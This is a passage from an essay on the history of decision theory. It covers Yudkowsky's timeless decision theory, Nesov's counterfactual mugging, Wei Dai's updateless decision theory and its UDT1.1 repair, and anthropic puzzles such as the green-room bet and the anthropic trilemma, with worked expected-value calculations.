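The paper applies this to Newcomb's problem through Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings, runs the copy to see which boxes it takes, and puts the million in the opaque box only if the copy takes that box alone. Andy chooses at 8 a.m., when nothing he does can physically affect the box. But his computation has the same output as the copy's, so the million is there only if he takes one box, and he therefore takes one.

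Yudkowsky argued that causal decision theorists make an exception of themselves. Someone who has watched a thousand games can predict that the next one-boxer will find a million dollars, yet when he plays, he treats his own choice as unrelated to what is in the box. Suppose the predictor has filled the box in 63 of 100 games. The causal agent might then think that taking both boxes has a 63% chance of paying $1,001,000. He should also gladly accept a $100 side bet that returns $500 if the box is full, since he values it at 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215. But he is taking both boxes, so the box is empty and he loses the $100. Yudkowsky had already described this error in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009). A causal agent can avoid the bet by predicting his own choice first, but he must then change his predictions whenever he considers choosing differently.

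TDT and evidential decision theory can give different answers. In another of the paper's examples, a gene makes people likely to chew gum and also likely to die of throat abscesses, while gum itself protects the throat. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die; among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. Most chewers have the gene, so chewing is evidence of a higher risk of death, and a simple evidential theorist avoids gum. An agent using TDT chews gum because the output of its computation doesn't affect whether it has the gene. Some evidential theorists argue that their theory also recommends chewing, but Yudkowsky notes that the same argument is supposed to make them take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

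In a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies, both players run the same computation, so either both cooperate or both refuse. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 5 each and mutual refusal 1 each, while a player who refuses against a cooperator gets 6 and leaves the other with 0. The copies compare 5 with 1 and cooperate. With these payoffs, an agent using TDT cooperates against other opponents only if its own cooperation raises the chance of theirs by more than 20 percentage points.

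Yudkowsky's paper also lists Bostrom's Meta-Newcomb problem among the cases that trouble causal decision theorists. The paper postpones a formal statement of the timeless algorithm and does not explain how to assign probabilities to the results of unfinished computations. Yudkowsky wrote that "ask a human mathematician" would do for the moment.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to LessWrong, described a problem in March 2009 that TDT could not settle. In his *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega, the reliable predictor of Newcomb's problem, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You know that Omega is honest and that it will never make you another offer. Should you pay? A commenter on the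 post later reported that someone named Korff had come up with the same problem by 2007.

| | Pay on tails | Refuse on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | +$10,000 | $0 |
| Tails | −$100 | $0 |
| Expected value before the toss | +$4,950 | $0 |
| Expected value after seeing tails | −$100 | $0 |

Anyone who heard about the game beforehand would want to be a person who pays. They could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if they later refused. Nesov ruled out such commitments by having you learn of the game only after the coin has landed. He added that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the branches of a many-worlds universe, so that you can't assume a version of you elsewhere gets the money.

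An agent that updates on the coin refuses to pay. Once it has seen tails, the probability of heads is zero, so the top row of the table drops out of the calculation. An evidential decision theorist may agree that paying is excellent evidence of what Omega would have done on heads, but this gives it no reason to pay if heads did not happen. A causal decision theorist refuses even before seeing the coin, if Omega has already scanned it. According to LessWrong's wiki page on *Updateless Decision Theory*, a causal agent would commit to paying only if it could do so before Omega scanned it to make the prediction, because nothing it does after the scan can change the result.

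Recognising that copies share a computation does not help, because the prediction matters only on heads. In July 2009 Yudkowsky discussed a version with larger stakes and wrote that paying was the only consistent answer, since an agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to pay. But he had no general theory that gave this answer. He wanted to decide as if he did not yet know how the coin had landed, but could not formalise this. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's answer to the single offer as undefined.

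A footnote on the wiki page on UDT mentions another way to reach the same answer. If Omega predicts you by simulating you, you might be the simulation. Suppose Omega runs the simulation only after heads, and the simulated person also hears that the coin landed tails. Someone who hears this could then give equal probability to being the real person after tails and the simulated one after heads. If both care about the real person's money, paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, even to a causal decision theorist. This argument assumes that the simulation is an observer you could be, but in Nesov's problem Omega only has to predict correctly.

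Readers who favoured paying imagined the coin landing heads. Omega would tell you that it would have given you $10,000, but had worked out that you would refuse to pay on tails, and you would wish you were someone who paid. A critic replied with a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, the expected value is (1 − p) × $4,950 for a policy of paying and p × $10,000 for refusing, so paying is better only if p is below about one third.

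Defenders of paying could accept that calculation, because they had no reason to think No-mega was as likely as Omega. But another reader asked why someone who has met Omega and seen tails should choose by old probabilities. If you may use the fact that you have met Omega and not No-mega, why not also use the fact that the coin landed tails? Defenders of paying therefore have to say which probabilities to start from.

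### Dai's algorithm

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, dated 13 August 2009, Dai asked readers to imagine themselves as the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has its own source code, S, and an input, X, a string of bits that records all the AI's memories and sensory data. It must return an output string, Y, which is the decision. To choose Y, it compares what would follow if S returned Y on input X with what would follow if S returned some other string, Z.

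An immediate consequence is that any program that calls S with input X will receive Y and continue running with it. Other consequences follow by logic. If a different program always gives the same output as S, choosing S's output also determines that program's output. The same goes for a program that returns only the first bit of S's output.

Dai then treated the physical universe as a program that contains S. The AI may not know which program this is, so its designer gives it a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on. The designer also gives it a utility function over their execution histories, E1, E2, E3 and so on, which are complete records of what happens when each program runs. If the AI's preferences about each universe don't depend on what happens in the others, the designer can express them as a probability for each program and a utility for each history.

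The AI cannot usually work out everything that follows from a choice. Dai therefore gave it a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that takes each possible output Y and returns a probability, P_Y, for every combination of histories. He did not explain how the subroutine would work. The algorithm returns the Y with the highest value of

EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(E1, E2, …) × U(E1, E2, …).

The algorithm never uses X to rule out universes and rescale the probabilities of the rest. X matters only because it identifies which calls to S the choice will determine. Dai's 2001 oracle also chose its answers without working out which instance of itself it was.

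Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the AI can lose money on heads rather than tails. The AI starts with $100. On heads, the program calls S and deducts $100 if the output is "give $100". On tails, it runs Omega's prediction of what S would return on heads, and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". With a perfect predictor and utility equal to money, the final balances are as follows.

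| | S pays on heads | S refuses on heads |
|---|---|---|
| Balance after heads | $0 | $100 |
| Balance after tails | $10,100 | $100 |
| Expected balance | $5,050 | $100 |

The difference is Nesov's $4,950. When the AI receives the input "heads", it still gives the tails run its full weight of one half, because its output affects that run through Omega's prediction. It therefore pays. Even with an imperfect predictor, paying is better if it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point, since paying costs $50 in expectation and each added point is worth $50.

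### Where ordinary updating returns

Dai included an example to show that his algorithm still learns from evidence. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The candidate worlds are the 3,628,800 possible orders of the ten balls, all equally likely. The AI's input is the list of colours drawn so far.

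Suppose the first ball was red. A Bayesian would now say 4/9 for the next one, since four of the remaining nine balls are red. Dai's algorithm keeps all the orders at their original weights. But it receives the input "red" only in the half of them that start with a red ball, and its answer to that input makes no difference to its score in the other half. Of all the orders, 2/9 begin with two reds and 5/18 begin with a red and then a white. The part of the expected score that depends on its answer q is therefore

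2/9 × log q + 5/18 × log(1 − q),

which is highest when q is 4/9. In Dai's sample run the first two balls are red, and the AI's prediction drops from 1/2 to 4/9 and then to 3/8, as a Bayesian's would.

On this account, ordinary updating is safe as long as the AI's response to what it sees has no effect on worlds where it would have seen something else. Those worlds then contribute the same amount whatever the AI does, so leaving them out cannot change which output is best. In counterfactual mugging, what happens on tails depends on what the AI does on heads, so leaving out the tails world changes the answer.

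Dai's last example extended the list of programs to every mathematical structure, on the hypothesis that all of them physically exist. He and Bostrom had discussed in 1998 what choosing could mean if every universe exists. In the 2009 theory, choosing means determining the output of S, and the AI tries to improve whichever parts of mathematics logically depend on that output. Dai listed two unsolved problems that this extension made as hard as possible: reasoning about mathematics you cannot fully work out, and translating vague human preferences into exact ones.

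In the comments, Yudkowsky congratulated Dai on perhaps solving one of his open problems. He said he had discussed a related dilemma with Bostrom, about agents who care about their copies, but had not thought of applying the same reasoning to every probability update. He first called the result "Dai's decision theory", but compromised on "Nesov-Dai decision theory" because both men seemed to think Nesov's idea was the important one.

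### Two copies with different numbers

In February 2010 Dai reported a flaw. In his example, Omega has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

A person can solve this easily by deciding that copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B. Dai's original algorithm cannot be relied on to do so, because it compares outputs only for the input it has received. Given the number 1, it has to work out what choosing A would imply about the copy that sees 2. If choosing A implies that the other copy also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other chooses B, and both options look worthless. If choosing A implies that the other copy chooses B, then both options look worth $10. Either way the options tie, so the algorithm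 may as well pick A. But copy 2 reasons the same way, also picks A, and both get nothing.

Dai's repaired version, UDT1.1, puts the input aside at first and compares complete policies, each of which assigns an output to every possible input.

| Output on seeing 1 | Output on seeing 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies are equally good. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way, and each then looks up its own number in the chosen policy. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the new rule as choosing the policy f with the highest value of

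EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability that mathematical intuition gives to the combination of histories E if the algorithm follows f. Nothing in this sum depends on the input, so the agent can do the calculation once and keep the result.

The wiki page gives a simpler case. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent using the original version of UDT might take $10 because it expects it would also have taken $10 after the other result. UDT1.1 compares policies, so it takes $20 whichever way the coin lands.

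One reader objected that the original version could handle the numbered copies if its mathematical intuition subroutine happened to give suitable probabilities. Another called this cheating, since the programmer would have to work out the right policy first and hide it in the subroutine. The repair avoids that but has to compare whole policies, and with two possible outputs and twenty possible inputs there are already more than a million of them.

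Dai drew a more worrying conclusion about agents with different goals. He had hoped that they could reach a fair outcome if each considered the logical connections between its decisions and the others'. But if those connections were not enough even for two copies with the same goal, agents might need an explicit procedure for combining their preferences.

### What remained unsolved

Both theories rely on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things that already follow from what you know. An agent with fixed code and a fixed input can return only one output, so all but one of the outputs it considers are logically impossible, though it does not yet know which. Yudkowsky accepted this in his paper and thought it caused nearly all the confusion about Newcomb's problem. Dai complained that he and Nesov talked confidently about logical connections between agents when nobody knew how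 to assign a probability to an unproved mathematical statement, or even whether doing so made sense. Yudkowsky answered that people reason this way all the time with good results, but agreed that a formal theory was missing.

Dai gave an example of how much depends on the missing part. Two similar agents play a prisoner's dilemma in turn, and the second has enough computing power to simulate the first exactly. After running the simulation, the second agent is certain of the first's move, so its own choice gives it no further evidence about that move, and it defects. The first agent expects this and defects too. The second might do better by not running the simulation, but in Dai's algorithm the mathematical intuition determines what to simulate, and the algorithm has no way to choose how the intuition works.

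Researchers at the renamed Machine Intelligence Research Institute returned to these questions. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) named policy selection and logical counterfactuals as promising subjects for research, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a successor to TDT. The wiki page on UDT, last edited in January 2025, still describes logical uncertainty as not properly formalised.

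The longest argument under Dai's August post was about games between different agents. Dai imagined two people who each design an AI, knowing that the AIs will play a single prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code. He thought the designers' choices were independent, so each should build an AI that refuses to cooperate. Yudkowsky replied that Dai was applying one line of reasoning to both designers and then calling their decisions independent. Dai asked about a designer who pretends to be convinced but secretly builds an AI that refuses to cooperate, and so beats the other designers' AIs.

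In a comment on Yudkowsky's summary of TDT, Dai illustrated the worry with a numerical example. Omega has two AIs that run TDT, and you submit a third, whose code the other two can read. Omega pairs AIs at random for a prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs of 5, 1, 6 and 0 used above, and does not tell them whom they face. If you submit an AI that runs CDT, each of Omega's AIs is equally likely to face its twin or your AI. Its expected payoff is ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5 if it cooperates and 1 if it refuses, so it cooperates. Your AI refuses and gets 6. If you submit an AI that runs TDT instead, everyone cooperates and your AI gets 5. Even someone who follows TDT should therefore submit the AI that runs CDT.

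Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed success for TDT only in problems where your payoff depends on what you decide and not on how you decide it. He also suggested that Omega's AIs might refuse to cooperate whenever someone submitted a causal AI, which would remove the reason for submitting one, but he couldn't say which side would get to fix its policy first. Nesov doubted that cooperation was guaranteed even between two agents who knew they both used TDT, because they might bargain over outcomes in which one cooperates for certain and the other only some of the time.

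Although Nesov had supplied the problem that led to UDT, he also had a more general criticism. He called it "rather vacuous" to say that an agent should choose a whole strategy, because such an agent is consistent almost by definition. If it always follows the plan it would have chosen at the start, it can never regret having no chance to commit itself. This leaves open what the agent should value and how it should find the best plan. Yudkowsky defended Dai's version, saying that it made the correct decision locally, whenever an input arrived, and did not need to fix a strategy once and for all from a privileged vantage point. Six months later, the problem of the numbered copies showed that local choices could fail, and Dai fixed this by having each copy work out the whole strategy before looking at its own input.

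## September 2009: anthropic puzzles meet updateless reasoning

Puzzles about anthropic reasoning first led Dai to updateless decision theory, and in September 2009, a few weeks after publishing the theory, he applied it to Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher. The philosopher tells physicists to skip an experiment because SIA already favours the theory of a larger universe by about a trillion to one. Dai turned this advice into a decision problem in which the experiment costs a dollar. If the physicists skip it and rely on the larger-universe theory, someone will build a power plant based on that theory. If the smaller-universe theory is true, the plant will blow up and kill somebody.

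UDT gives each theory a probability of one half and leaves it there, since an updateless agent never treats its own existence as evidence. But the agent's decision algorithm runs about a trillion times as often in the larger universe, so its decision has about a trillion times as many consequences there. Suppose N agents face the choice in the smaller universe, and let V be the value of a life in dollars. Compared with running the experiment, a policy of skipping it is worth

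½ × N × (1 − V) + ½ × 10^12 × N × 1,

which is positive unless a life is worth more than about a trillion dollars. An agent that uses SIA and thinks only about its own power plant gets the same answer, because it weighs a dollar against a one-in-a-trillion chance of a death.

The updateless agent therefore follows the philosopher's advice without believing that the larger theory is more likely. Whether the advice is acceptable now depends on whether a dollar each for a trillion people can make up for one death. Dai compared this with Yudkowsky's earlier question of whether it is worse to torture one person or to put a speck of dust in the eye of each of an enormous number of people. In Dai's view, UDT turns anthropic problems in general into ethical ones.

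Someone with firmer views about evidence than about ethics could use this link to adjust their ethics, and someone with firmer views about ethics could do the reverse. Dai had tried both. Reasoning from evidence to ethics had led him to argue for valuing people according to a measure of complexity, much as UDASSA weighted observer-moments. Reasoning from ethics to evidence had led him to suspect that the choice of prior probabilities is more or less arbitrary. He also acknowledged that tying the two subjects together so closely might be a mistake.

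The calculation assumes that the agent adds up what happens to everyone. An agent that cares about the average result per person gives the two universes equal weight, and it runs the experiment if it values a life at more than two dollars. One reader described a case where adding up fails, an endless list of theories in which each has a trillion times as many observers as the one before and half the prior probability. SIA makes each theory half a trillion times as likely as its predecessor, so the weights add up to infinity and no theory is the most likely. Another reader took this as some support for measuring what happens in a universe as a fraction of its population.

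The commenter SforSingularity cared only about the real universe, and so would pay the dollar. Dai replied that if you expect to face problems like counterfactual mugging, you will want your future self to care about possibilities that did not happen, because you expect to gain from it.

Others doubted that the philosopher was being unreasonable. The known universe has kept getting bigger as science has advanced, so anyone who had always bet on a bigger one would have done well. A critic pointed out that the steady-state theory lost to the Big Bang theory even though it implied a larger universe. The reply was that the philosopher need not be right about every choice between theories, as long as the universe turns out to be very big.

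### Accepting SIA or giving up anthropic reasoning

In a comment on Dai's original post, Yudkowsky had written that taking the algorithm at face value amounts to either accepting SIA or rejecting anthropic reasoning entirely, depending on your viewpoint. In his example, you wake in a red room if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, someone creates one copy of you in a red room and a googolplex of copies, an enormous number, in green rooms. You wake and see that your room is red.

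SSA makes tails nearly certain, because on heads you would almost certainly have seen green. An agent using UDT acts as if tails had a probability of 1/2. SIA also gives 1/2, since each outcome puts exactly one person in a red room. Someone who refuses to reason anthropically also gets 1/2, considering only that a person in a red room would exist either way.

The two interpretations give different answers when the number of people in your position depends on the coin. In September, Yudkowsky described such a case, using a binary digit of pi that nobody involved had looked up in place of the coin. If the digit is 1, a billion copies of you wake in green rooms and one in a red room. If it is 0, one copy wakes in a green room and a billion in red rooms. If you wake in a red room, SIA gives odds of a billion to one that the digit is 0, while someone who does not update still assigns that a probability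 of 50%. Yudkowsky could see no answer besides these two that might be coherent.

An updateless agent can behave either way, depending on the stakes. A reader suggested offering each copy in a red room a bet that costs $1,000 and returns $1,001 if the digit is 0. An agent that adds up its copies' money values this at ½ × 10^9 × $1 − ½ × $1,000, or almost $500 million, and accepts, as an agent using SIA would. But if the copies in red rooms must decide together on a single bet for the whole group, that bet is worth ½ × $1 − ½ × $1,000, which is negative, so the agent refuses, as if it had never updated.

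Yudkowsky was more concerned with belief, and he thought that anyone who answered 50% would have trouble with Boltzmann brains. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann had suggested that our orderly surroundings might be a chance fluctuation in a much larger, disordered universe. But small fluctuations are more common than large ones, so for every fluctuation the size of the visible universe, there would be an immense number that produced only a single brain, which had one thought and fell apart. Most of these brains would experience something like television static.

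The natural reason to think you are not a Boltzmann brain is that your experience is orderly, and very few Boltzmann brains have orderly experiences. Someone who answers 50% in the red room cannot use this argument, because their answer assumes that having an experience tells you nothing if somebody was bound to have it. With enough random brains, one is bound to have exactly your experience. Random fluctuation is also the simpler hypothesis, so on this view you should believe it and expect the world to dissolve in the next moment. If the world carries on as usual, that is no evidence against the hypothesis either, because a few of the random brains would experience that too. Bostrom had rejected the narrowest reference class for much the same reason.

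Yudkowsky would not accept that conclusion, but to avoid it he had to appeal to how many copies of him there were or how real each one was, and he admitted that he could not define either. Dai replied that an AI running UDT would never conclude that it was or was not a Boltzmann brain, because its algorithm runs in both settings. At most, it could recognise that most of the good it can do by choosing well occurs near copies that are not Boltzmann brains. The AI can use this to decide how to act, but it does not give Yudkowsky a reason to expect an orderly next moment.

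### Eighteen green rooms and two red ones

The next day Yudkowsky argued for the opposite conclusion, that an agent should not update on anthropic evidence. He again used an unknown digit of pi as the coin. On heads, someone creates eighteen copies of you in green rooms and two in red rooms. On tails, there are two in green rooms and eighteen in red. You wake in a green room and therefore give heads a probability of 90%.

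The experimenter then makes the same offer to every copy in a green room. If they all accept, every copy in a green room gets $1 and every copy in a red room loses $3. You care equally about all your copies, and utility equals money. If the copies accept, the group gains 18 − 6 = $12 on heads and loses 54 − 2 = $52 on tails. The expected value of accepting therefore depends on when you calculate it:

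- after waking in a green room, 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = +$5.60
- before the experiment, 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20

Before the experiment, you want all your copies to refuse the offer, but each copy that wakes in a green room and updates on that will want to accept. An agent that could rewrite its own code in advance would therefore remove the part that updates.

Yudkowsky at first suspected a counting error, because the update favors heads, which is also when more copies are in green rooms to collect the money. To rule this out, he replaced the money with paperclips and imagined copies that care about nothing else. If everyone in a green room accepts, the experimenter makes one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. If they disagree, the experimenter destroys five. Accepting has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 paperclips for a copy who sees a green room, but 0.5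 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 before the copies see their rooms. The conflict remains, although no copy is selfish and the number of winners no longer affects the prize.

Yudkowsky explained this to his colleague Marcello Herreshoff, who answered that nobody wants to build conscious AIs, so of course AIs should not use anthropic reasoning. Yudkowsky thought that people who would leave such a confusing kind of reasoning out of an AI should perhaps not use it themselves. But giving it up brought back the problem of Boltzmann brains. He still did not want to give up the update, even though he thought that a decision system's choosing to rewrite itself was a compelling objection to it.

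### Bostrom's division of responsibility

Bostrom suggested a way out in conversation with Yudkowsky. A copy in a green room could keep its 90% but take only its share of the responsibility for the outcome. On heads, eighteen copies make the decision, so each is responsible for 1/18 of the paperclip gained. On tails there are two, so each is responsible for half of the three paperclips lost. Accepting is then worth

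0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.1,

and the copy refuses, as it would have wanted to beforehand. The money version gives 0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = −$2, so the copy refuses there too.

This works for any numbers. Suppose world i has prior probability p_i, contains n_i copies that face the decision, and produces a result U_i if they all accept. Updating on being one of those copies multiplies the weight of the world by n_i, and taking an equal share divides the result by n_i. The expected value for one copy is

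Σ (p_i × n_i / D) × (U_i / n_i) = (Σ p_i × U_i) / D,

where D is the expected number of copies that face the decision. The sum on the right is the expected value before the experiment. D is 10 in Yudkowsky's problem, which is why the two answers are exactly a tenth of −1 paperclip and −$20. Dividing by D never changes which choice is best.

This works only if the update weights each outcome by its number of deciders. SIA always does this, but SSA does it here only because there are twenty copies whichever way the coin lands. In Armstrong's version of the incubator, which creates one person on heads and two on tails, suppose everyone is offered a bet that, if all accept, makes three paperclips on tails and destroys two on heads. Beforehand, the bet's expected value is 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 2 = +1/2. SIA with shared responsibility gives 2/3 × 3/2 − 1/3 × 2 = +1/3, so each person accepts. SSA with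 shared responsibility gives 1/2 × 3/2 − 1/2 × 2 = −1/4, so each person refuses.

Bostrom had rejected SIA, so he could not apply the shares in the same way to a problem like this one. With SSA, the person in the incubator gets the original answer of +0.5 only by taking full responsibility. Armstrong later noted that an agent's choices depend on both its anthropic probabilities and how much responsibility it takes for a joint decision.

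Yudkowsky's first reaction to Bostrom's idea was "Ewwww", though he was not comfortable concluding that he was a Boltzmann brain either. He did not say what was wrong with Bostrom's idea. One difficulty is that a 1/18 share of responsibility does not correspond to anything a copy does. Any copy in a green room can stop the bet by refusing, and if all the copies run the same program, each one's choice settles what they all do. The rule also requires an exact count of the decision-makers. Dai's old question about a clone with a 10% defect applies here, because it is unclear how much responsibility such a clone should take.

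One reader found a more natural interpretation of Bostrom's shares, as the chances of being the copy whose answer counts. Suppose the experimenter picks one copy in a green room at random and follows only that copy's answer. The copies all answer alike, so this does not affect the result. Waking in a green room favours heads by nine to one. But the chance that your answer counts is 1/18 on heads and 1/2 on tails, which favours tails by nine to one. If you assume that your answer counts, heads is back to 50% and accepting is worth −$20. The original problem has no such random choice, though, so a copy that reasons this way has to imagine one.

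### Marbles instead of copies

A reader called Psy-Kosh questioned whether the problem was anthropic at all. In Psy-Kosh's version, twenty ordinary people first agree on a strategy. The coin then determines whether they draw from a bucket with eighteen green marbles and two red ones, or from one with two green and eighteen red. Each person draws and keeps one marble without showing it to the others. Those who drew green decide whether to accept the bet, on the same terms as before.

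Yudkowsky objected because he thought Psy-Kosh meant to ask only one randomly chosen person. When Psy-Kosh explained that everyone with a green marble would have to agree, Yudkowsky accepted that the problems were equivalent and called this an extremely good point. In Psy-Kosh's version, nobody is copied and everyone exists regardless of the outcome. Someone who draws a green marble should clearly be 90% sure that the bucket was mostly green, yet the group does better if the people with green marbles refuse. Psy-Kosh said that if Yudkowsky's argument ruled out anthropic updating, it would also rule out ordinary Bayesian updating.

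To find what goes wrong, consider one player before the draw and suppose that everyone who gets a green marble will accept.

| Coin and your marble | Probability | Result for the group | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, green | 9/20 | +$12 | +$5.40 |
| Heads, red | 1/20 | +$12 | +$0.60 |
| Tails, green | 1/20 | −$52 | −$2.60 |
| Tails, red | 9/20 | −$52 | −$23.40 |

The four contributions add up to −$20. Updating on a green marble keeps only the two green rows, which add up to +$2.80, and dividing by the 1/2 chance of drawing green gives $5.60. But the policy of accepting also affects the outcome when you draw red, because other people then hold the green marbles and follow the same policy. The two red rows add up to −$22.80.

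According to Dai, this link between the green and red cases makes updating unsafe. A later LessWrong post, *SUDT*, argues that Psy-Kosh's problem is a type of counterfactual mugging.

Psy-Kosh still thought that people should update. In the discussion, someone proposed a smaller game with two players and two marbles, one always green and the other green on heads and red on tails. A player who draws green should give heads a probability of 2/3, but the proposer suggested that the group should plan as if it were 1/2. Psy-Kosh accepted that unusual payment rules could require a player to act as if the probability were 1/2, but insisted that the player should still believe it was 2/3.

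The problem later circulated on LessWrong as a story about charity. Ten people who want to help children in Africa go into separate rooms, and an experimenter flips a coin. He makes one of them a decider if it lands heads and nine if it lands tails. Each decider knows their own role but not how many other deciders there are. If the deciders all say "yea", the experimenter gives a charity $100 on heads or $1,000 on tails. If they all say "nay", he gives $700 either way, and if they disagree he gives nothing.

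| | All say "yea" | All say "nay" |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows their role | $550 | $700 |
| After learning you are a decider | $910 | $700 |
| The same, with shared responsibility | $110 | $140 |

The $910 is 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100. With Bostrom's shares, "yea" is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110, and "nay" is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. The poster would not accept "UDT says so" as a solution and wanted to know where the reasoning behind the $910 goes wrong.

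One reader replied that the story was an anthropic problem even if it had no copies in it. In this reader's view, anthropic problems are confusing because a decision-maker has to work out which other decisions are linked to its own, not because they involve consciousness or existence. Others disagreed, including one who said that the problem is an argument against voting according to your updated probability when only some people get a vote, and has little to do with whether your existence is evidence.

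### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson thought Yudkowsky was too quick to blame anthropic updating. Game theory has plenty of ordinary cases in which people make a plan and later want to abandon it, and Hanson wanted to see first whether the usual ways of dealing with those cases would work here.

Dai answered that he and Yudkowsky were questioning Bayesian updating in general, and that the anthropic case was one application. UDT seemed to remove this kind of inconsistency from every single-agent problem, including Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver (who cannot remember which junctions he has passed). Dai said that games between several agents were still an open problem. Hanson found it odd to claim success everywhere except in those games, since the ordinary inconsistencies of game theory all involve several agents.

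Dai offered a simple test. A decides whether to cheat B, and B then decides whether to punish A, which would also harm B. B would like to commit to punishment in advance, but once A has cheated, B would rather avoid the harm. Dai said that B's mistake is to treat the cheating as a settled fact. If A can predict B, then B's disposition to punish makes A less likely to cheat.

But Dai also saw that A could reason the same way and decide to cheat whatever B does, expecting B to predict this and see that punishment is pointless. The game then has two stable outcomes. In one, A is honest because B would punish cheating, and in the other, A cheats because B would not. Game theorists usually rule out the first because B would not carry out the threat once A had cheated. UDT gives up this way of choosing between the outcomes, and Dai had no replacement. His answer to Hanson therefore covers the green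 rooms, where all the copies want the same thing, but not the conflicts Hanson had in mind.

The statistician Radford Neal later took a line close to Hanson's in *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* (2023), which discusses the problem from Yudkowsky's "Outlawing Anthropics" in its marble form. Neal kept the 90% and ordinary decision theory, and denied that they conflict with the original plan. One person's acceptance matters only if everyone else with a green marble accepts too. If each of them does so independently with probability p, accepting is worth

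0.9 × $12 × p^17 − 0.1 × $52 × p.

If the group has agreed to refuse, p is close to zero and nobody gains by breaking the agreement. Accepting is worthwhile only if p is above about 0.955.

That shows the good plan is stable, but the bad one is stable too. Neal agreed that you should accept if everyone else is certain to accept. Refusing would lower the group's expected result from −$20 to −$22.80, because a bet you stopped would usually have won. Ordinary decision theory can therefore sustain an agreement to refuse, but it gives players already following the bad plan no reason to leave it.

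Neal also reversed the payments, so that the group wins $3 for each red marble and loses $1 for each green one. If everyone with a green marble always accepts, the expected result is $20. If each of them accepts with a probability of about 95.5%, independently of the others, it rises to $21.09. When two people have green marbles, both accept 91% of the time, but when eighteen do, all of them accept only 44% of the time, so the bet goes ahead less often when it would lose. Exact copies running the same deterministic program cannot do this, because they all give the same answer. Neal thought that this made Yudkowsky's copies a poor guide to how real people should choose. Critics replied that Neal had solved a different problem, since Yudkowsky had asked about deciders who reach the same answer by the same reasoning.

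### Winning the lottery by copying yourself

Later in September, Yudkowsky turned from what copies should do to what they should expect. *The Anthropic Trilemma* describes a person who runs as a computer program and buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. The draw depends on a quantum event, so every ticket wins in some branch of the universe. The program stops before the draw. If the ticket loses, the computer simply restarts the program. If it wins, the computer makes a trillion copies and wakes them for ten seconds, long enough to see that they have won. It then stops the copies, checks that they are identical bit by bit, merges them into one program and restarts it.

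If every copy adds to the weight of an experience, the winning branch has a weight of 10^12 × 10^−9 = 1,000 when the copies wake, compared with about 1 for all the losing branches. You should therefore be about 99.9% sure that you will wake to news that you have won. Hal Finney's longshot bet of 1997 had given the same odds. Yudkowsky added the merger, which removes the copies but leaves you a winner. A brief use of extra computing power seems to have sent you into the winning branch permanently, though nobody else would notice anything unusual.

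Yudkowsky listed five possible responses, which he called the horns of a trilemma, and found none satisfactory. One is to accept that the trick works and that people could steer their own future experience this way.

Bostrom gave another answer when Yudkowsky put the problem to him. You should expect to have won the lottery after five seconds, and to have lost it after fifteen. The first prediction counts the trillion copies, and the second counts the single program that remains after the merger. Each seems right for its own time, but together they break a basic rule of probability:

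P(won at 15 s) = P(won at 15 s, given won at 5 s) × P(won at 5 s) + P(won at 15 s, given lost at 5 s) × P(lost at 5 s).

Whether someone has won or lost after five seconds, the result will be the same ten seconds later, so the right-hand side is about 1 × 0.999 + 0 × 0.001, or 99.9%. Bostrom's answer for the left-hand side is about one in a billion. Armstrong returned to the trilemma in 2011 in *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* and found that expectations like these would let someone take his money through a series of trades.

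A third response denies that any later person is you in a sense that matters. Yudkowsky would then have no more reason to expect to be Yudkowsky in five seconds than to be Britney Spears. A selfish person might also jump off a cliff without worrying, since somebody else would hit the bottom, and Yudkowsky could not believe this.

You could also deny that extra copies add any weight. Yudkowsky thought that this led back to Boltzmann brains, since in a large enough universe at least one copy of every experience exists. It might not stop the trick either, because each copy could notice a slightly different detail and then forget it before the merger, so that for ten seconds there were a trillion different people. Bostrom (2006) had already rejected this response in *Quantity of experience*, which argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences. The paper also allows for a fractional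 number of experiences when a computer has unreliable parts or does some of its work in parallel.

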